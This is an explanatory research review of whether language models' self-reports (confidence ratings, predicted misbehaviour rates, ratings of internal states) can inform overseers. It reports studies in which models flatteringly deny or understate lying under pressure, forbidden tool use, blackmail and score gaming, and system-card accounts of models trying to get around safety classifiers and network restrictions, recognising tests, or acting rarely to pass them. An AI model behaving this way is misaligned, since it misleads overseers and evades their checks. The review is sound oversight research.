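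If training had taught the model to read one internal signal, performance on both tasks should have improved. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Timing could also matter, because the model rated its confidence after answering but chose between the questions before answering either. The signal Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma forms just after the answer, so it would not have been available when the model chose.

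*ConfTuner* provides more direct evidence that confidence ratings can rely heavily on outside cues. The researchers trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o, whose internal activity it can't access. Llama's ratings had an average AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.595 for GPT-4o's own. In another test, where Llama had to state its confidence before answering, training still raised its AUROC from 0.595 to 0.643, more than half the gain when it answered first. The model might have had an internal sense of whether it knew the subject, but it had no answer to evaluate.

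The trained models' confidence also partly reflected their average accuracy on the training questions. A version of Llama trained on school mathematics was right about 80% of the time there, but only about a third of the time on the Wikipedia questions, where its ECE was 0.231. The version trained on the Wikipedia questions had an ECE of 0.041 on them. A model calibrated on one type of question can therefore be badly calibrated on another.

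Reports about decisions allow a stricter control for general knowledge. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, such as between apartments, using randomly generated weights for features like natural light and quiet surroundings. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't infer them from what people generally want in an apartment. The models could still report the weights with some accuracy, and training on such reports made them more accurate, including for choices the researchers hadn't trained. But a weight is a lasting tendency in a model's choices, while a model has to assess its confidence anew for each answer.

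### Matching words to the model's own uncertainty

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to report their own uncertainty, whether or not their answers were right. They sampled ten answers to each question and, for each answer, calculated the share of the other nine that were compatible with it. They converted this share into one of nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain" (60% became "likely"), and trained the model on answers that included the phrase.

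Training raised the faithfulness score of the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 from 0.52 to 0.78 on trivia questions, with similar results on two other question sets. That is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model can score by hedging everything at 50%, as explained earlier, but the trained model used all nine phrases. It wrote "impossible" in 34% of its answers, "somewhat doubtful" in 16% and "very likely" in 7.5%. If it had used the phrases this often but at random, it would have scored about 0.63, so its choice of phrase followed its uncertainty to some extent.

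Training clearly added levels here, since the original model rarely hedged. The trained model used the nine phrases unevenly, which is equivalent to using about five equally often. A numerical version scored slightly higher, at 0.81, but almost never gave values below 0.1 or above 0.8. Staying near the middle also raises the score on this measure, so the higher score doesn't show that numbers were more precise than words.

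The method does not make the model more truthful. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it learns to report that it is certain of that answer.

### Producing outcomes at a stated rate

A model can state a probability correctly and still not follow it when sampling. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to flip an imaginary coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. For most of the distributions they tested, the model could correctly name the distribution's type and parameters but could not sample from it.

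They trained it on groups of 64 replies to the same prompt. Each reply's reward was twice the difference between the target probability of its outcome and that outcome's share of the other 63 replies. Suppose heads should come up 30% of the time but appears in 43 of the 64 replies. Each "heads" then gets 2 × (0.30 − 42/63) = −0.73, and each "tails" gets 2 × (0.70 − 20/63) = +0.77, so training makes "tails" more likely.

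Arabi and colleagues measured error as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between actual and target probabilities. They then subtracted the error expected from a perfect sampler. Training reduced the remaining error from 0.48 to 0.10 on most of the distributions used in training, and from 0.59 to 0.38 on five types left out of training. The probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell to 4.1%, a large improvement but still about eight times the target.

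The size of the reward mattered most for rare outcomes. In one comparison, the researchers told the model only whether an outcome was too common or too rare. This worked about as well for most distributions but failed where many outcomes had small probabilities. In a group of 64 replies, an outcome with a target of 0.1% looks too common if even one other reply contains it and too rare otherwise. The model therefore gets the same feedback for any target below about 1.6%, and would keep raising the outcome's probability until that probability reached about 1.1%.

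These experiments show that a model can learn to connect a written probability with how often it produces something, and that the connection is least accurate for small probabilities. Small probabilities matter when an operator needs to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 0.1% chance. The results don't show that the model knows its own confidence, because the targets came from the prompt.

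## What coarse self-reports can and cannot tell an overseer

An overseer who asks a model how sure it is of an answer is asking about something the model has just computed. But how often the model would lie under pressure depends on its behaviour in thousands of situations. No single run contains that rate, so the model has to predict it, much as an outsider would.

### Predicted and measured misbehaviour

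In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such predictions with what models did in nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure, giving in to mistaken users, demographic bias and forbidden actions by AI agents. They tested nine models from six laboratories. Three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) ran both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

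Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation of whether a model gives in to a user, each condition is an academic subject such as law. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, and a user then insists that a different option is right. The measured rate is the share of its correct answers that the model gives up. Separately, the researchers described the situation to the same model and asked it to predict, as a whole number, how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. They correlated the predicted and measured rates across conditions and averaged the correlations over models and evaluations, leaving out cases where a model's behaviour hardly varied or was too noisy to predict.

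They also tried giving the model more information, asking about "capable AI agents in general", and predicting its behaviour without asking it anything:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation | Chance of putting two conditions in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 | 51% |
| Same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 55% |
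| Choice of the situation in which it would be likelier to act | 0.22 | 57% |
| Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 56% |
| Same record, but Claude Sonnet 4 makes the prediction | 0.28 | 59% |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | 0.24 | 58% |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 59% |
| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 61% |
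| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 68% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes bell curves. Models predicted their own behaviour much better when they saw the exact items, but asking them about AI agents in general worked just as well (the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance). Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Each model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, but little knowledge of how they themselves differ from it. In the experiments described earlier, models likewise showed no privileged access to their own sentence probabilities.

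This result would mean little if all models behaved alike. Models do find nearly the same subjects hard, with only about 4% of the reliable variation specific to one model. But in an evaluation where customers press an airline's AI agent to break company policy, about 97% was specific to one model. Other models' behaviour did not predict a model's own behaviour there (correlation −0.09), and the models' self-reports were little better, with correlations of 0.01 when based on a description and 0.11 when based on the test items. These last figures are weak evidence by themselves, since the evaluation had only seven conditions and the items showed only how each conversation began.

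The larger models' reports were not clearly more accurate than the smaller ones'. The difference was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which does not rule out a real improvement. Training four models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict it, but only for the kind of question they had trained on. The training also changed the behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B's tendency to say yes shifted by 27 points on average, so a report learned from the old record could be out of date as soon as training ended.

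Personality questionnaires give similar results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.09 between models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of their behaviour, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Even how wordy models said they were hardly predicted how many words they wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

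*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that self-reports do predict behaviour under narrow conditions: the question is about one specific behaviour, the model faces the task in the same session, and the behaviour doesn't depend much on context. Part of that agreement may not be self-knowledge. If a model has just written that it would refuse, that statement is in its input when the task arrives, and the model may simply stay consistent with it. An overseer usually wants to know how the model will behave in other conversations, where the statement is absent.

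### When every answer is 0%

One of the nine evaluations, PropensityBench, tests whether an agent under growing pressure uses a tool it has been told not to use. When asked how often they would do this, the models answered 0% in nearly every condition. Among the models whose behaviour varied enough to be included, the measured rates averaged about 42%.

If a model gives the same answer in every situation, an overseer who can examine only a few situations can't use that answer to choose between them, because it doesn't rank them. The overseer also can't use it to show that one version of a model is worse than another. (A correlation with a constant is undefined, so Blandfort and Pawar scored it as zero.)

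Average error hides this failure. Across all the evaluations, direct self-reports were off by an average of 25 points, compared with 27 for the question about AI agents in general, even though the general question ordered the conditions better. A model that always writes 0% for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of cases is off by only one point.

The wording of the question may explain some of the zeros. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar kept the description the same and changed only the subject of the final question, from "you" to AI agents. The share of answers that were exactly 0 fell from 72% to 49%. They suggest that a model asked what it would do states a policy, such as "I would not", while a model asked about AI agents estimates a frequency.

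Forced comparisons partly avoid this problem because the model never has to state an incriminating number. The researchers described two situations and asked in which one the model would be more likely to act. On PropensityBench, the correlation was 0.21, compared with zero for stated rates. Each reply of "A" or "B" carries only a little information, unlike a string of zeros, which carries none, but many comparisons together produce a ranking.

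However, a ranking doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The top-ranked situation might lead to misbehaviour in 40% of cases or in 0.04%. Comparisons also weren't always better than stated rates. When the models could see the exact items, comparisons averaged 0.22 and stated rates 0.24. Comparisons were much better on PropensityBench (0.32 against 0.06) but much worse at predicting which subjects a model would do well in (0.09 against 0.43), where the model has no misbehaviour to deny.

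Other attempts to get past the denial mostly failed. In one, borrowed from survey research, the model saw a list of behaviours and reported only how many it would engage in. Comparing the counts with and without the sensitive behaviour should show how often the model engages in it, without requiring an open admission, but the correlation with actual behaviour was 0.00. A slang prompt that called the behaviour normal for AI models worked only on Llama 4 Maverick (0.47). Describing the behaviour more explicitly made the self-reports worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated on average that it would exploit a flawed scoring rule 75% of the time, but 0% when the description said that this meant picking wrong answers for points.

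### How far the reports flatter the model

Even when the answers vary, they are usually too low. These are average errors in percentage points, where a negative number means that the prediction was below the measured rate:

| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer when a user objects | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | −2 | +31 |
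| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die, when its goals are under threat | −33 | −17 |
| Answering questions correctly | −8 | −15 |

Across the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the model's answers about itself were 15 points lower on average than its answers about AI agents in general, and 9 points lower when it saw the exact items. For correct answers, where a high number is flattering, asking about the model itself raised the prediction, so a preference for small numbers alone doesn't explain the gap. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it's less secure than their planned comparisons, although they had predicted in advance that the reports would be too low.

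An overseer can't correct for the bias by adding back a fixed amount, because it ranges from 2 to 42 points. To know which correction to apply, the overseer would have to measure the behaviour itself. Switching to the general question doesn't fully solve the problem, because it overstated one kind of misbehaviour by 31 points and understated another by 35.

### Failures too rare for a percentage

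The behaviours in this study were common, often occurring in tens of percent of cases. Overseers of a deployed system worry about much rarer failures. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it fails 1,000 times a day, and at 0.001%, it fails 10 times. A model limited to whole percentages should report 0% in both cases, even if it estimates its own failure rate perfectly and reports it honestly. Any rate that produces fewer than 5,000 failures a day rounds to 0%.

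The overseer could instead ask for the number of failures per million requests. This removes the rounding, but there is little reason to expect a good answer from models whose reports can be 42 points too low. It would also be hard to train models to do this, because under the Brier score, a model whose real failure rate is 0.001% loses only about one millionth of a point by reporting 0.1%. The small model that learned to flip imaginary coins had the same difficulty with rare outcomes.

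Counting failures works much better here. A sample of 3,000 requests, or about four minutes of traffic, is usually enough to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%. The sample contains at least one failure 95% of the time at the higher rate, and none 97% of the time at the lower rate. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.001% takes about 300,000 requests without a failure, or seven hours of traffic.

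These figures assume that a grader recognises every failure and raises no false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of a million harmless requests a day, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and 10 real failures would make up only 1% of what it flags. People would have to check the flagged cases, but they would check about a thousand a day instead of a million.

Monitoring has found behaviour this rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document on safety and capability tests released with the model, reports occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together, these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that the company monitored. At a million completions a day, 0.01% would be 100 incidents, and a self-report in whole percentages would again be 0%.

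### Numeric ratings of internal states

An overseer may also ask what state a model is in, for example how happy it is on a scale from 0 to 9. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether such ratings track anything inside the network. They had small open models hold 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about everyday topics such as planning meals. At each turn, they asked for a rating of one of four states: wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity. Each question went to a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings. For comparison, they measured how far the model's internal activity pointed in a direction associated with that state, such as the direction that separates happy text from sad text.

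The ratings themselves were almost useless, because a model that always writes its most probable digit keeps giving the same one or few values. The researchers therefore averaged the digits weighted by their probabilities, the technique described earlier for recovering finer confidence values. In Llama 3.2 3B, these averages had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the internal measure. Steering the model along a state's direction also moved the rating as expected, so the state was one of the rating's causes. The first version of the paper presented numeric self-report as a workable tool for tracking such states.

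The revised version, retitled *Don't Ask*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It compares each rating with the model's internal state before and after the question. Asking the question shifted the internal measure by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and the ratings followed the later state far more closely than the earlier one. An overseer who wants to know how a conversation has affected a model needs to know the earlier state.

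The ratings also weren't specific to what the question asked about. In six of seven models, a rating of one state was on average more strongly associated with the internal measure of some other state than with the measure of the state being rated. A model's ratings of its own state were associated with its ratings of the user's state nearly as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings didn't match the state before the question any more closely.

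The internal reading taken after the question comes from the same run that produces the rating, so it may partly reflect the rating itself, which would exaggerate their agreement. These experiments also concern emotional states, so they don't show that asking about confidence disturbs it to the same degree, though Kim and Kang's experiments did show a smaller effect of that kind on token scores. Measuring internal confidence both before and after asking about it would show how much of its agreement with the rating comes from the question itself.

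### How laboratories use self-reports

Anthropic asks its models about themselves mainly to assess their welfare. In automated interviews, Claude Opus 5's ratings of its own sentiment were among the highest and most consistent of any model the company had tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, also describes that model's ratings as highly consistent across repeated interviews.

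But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. The behaviour predictions in Blandfort and Pawar's study also had reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95 between repeated sets of answers, yet they contained almost no information about the particular model. A model that has learned a stock answer will repeat it reliably. Anthropic's own models raise this doubt. The concern Opus 5 expressed most often was that it can't introspect reliably, and Mythos 5.1 often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. These remarks are also self-reports, so they don't settle whether the ratings are accurate. Martorell and Bianchi note that when Anthropic compared an earlier model's sentiment ratings with internal emotion probes, it found at most moderate correlations, and that Anthropic read the probes only after the question.

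A precise-looking number can depend heavily on what the model has just read. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the model's estimate of a 41% chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. The estimate fell to between 15% and 35% after the model received the draft system card and extensive internal documents. New information should change an estimate, so the drop isn't necessarily an error, but the last digit of "41%" meant very little.

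For alignment, the summaries of both system cards rely on behaviour instead, including automated audits, monitoring of use inside the company and tests by outside groups. They treat stated confidence as something to check. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score after subtracting wrong answers was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

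Some honesty tests make more limited use of a model's statements. MASK, which both cards include, first records what a model asserts about a claim under a neutral prompt, then checks whether the model contradicts that statement under pressure. The first statement serves only as a baseline for later behaviour, so the model doesn't need to know how often it lies.

### Asking or measuring

Direct measurement also has limits, especially when the test differs from the situation that matters. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the descriptions of their evaluations, then observed how each model behaved in them. This was their most expensive method, but its average correlation with the original evaluations was only 0.14, lower than for the forced comparisons. For the blackmail-type scenarios, however, it was the best method, with a correlation of 0.56.

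Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the evidence on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. A model might also pass any test of ordinary length if it were good at taking an action deliberately but very rarely, which is one of the abilities tested in Anthropic's September card.

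These gaps are the best argument for asking the model as well, because asking takes very little effort. How much it helps depends on what the overseer is choosing between. Suppose misbehaviour rates vary between situations with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the overseer can test only one situation in five. If the correlations above hold and rates follow a bell curve, choosing by direct self-report finds situations with misbehaviour rates about 1 point above average. The figure is about 6 points for forced comparisons and about 15 points for other models' measured behaviour. With other models' behaviour controlled for, a model's predictions from the exact items still added a little information (a partial correlation of 0.12), while its direct self-reports added nothing detectable.

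Stated confidence in finished work is more useful. An AUROC of 0.75 is within the range published for factual questions. At that level, if mistakes are rare, checking the least confident fifth of a model's answers would catch about 54% of its mistakes, compared with 20% for a random fifth. The model has to use enough different confidence values for a fifth of its answers to be picked out, but the values don't have to be accurate.

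A model's denial that it has a dangerous tendency deserves almost no weight. If one model in ten has the tendency, and 99% of those models deny it, as do all the models without it, a denial lowers the chance that a given model has it only from 10% to 9.9%. In principle, an admission would be much stronger evidence, because models without the tendency would rarely make one. But in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, prompts that pushed models to admit more made their answers match their behaviour less closely, so an overseer can't get useful admissions just by demanding them.

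Relying on self-reports could also make them worse. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz warns that a developer who depends on reports and emotion probes may end up optimising those measures instead of what they are meant to measure. The same could happen with reports of misbehaviour, since it is easier to train a model to write "0%" than to make the number true. Kocielnik and colleagues found a possible case of this. Models that expressed strong intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses on tests of implicit bias, so an audit based on their stated intentions would have ranked them the wrong way round. They recommend testing safety-relevant behaviour in separate sessions, with tests designed for that behaviour, and warn that using self-reports instead could lead to misleading safety certificates.
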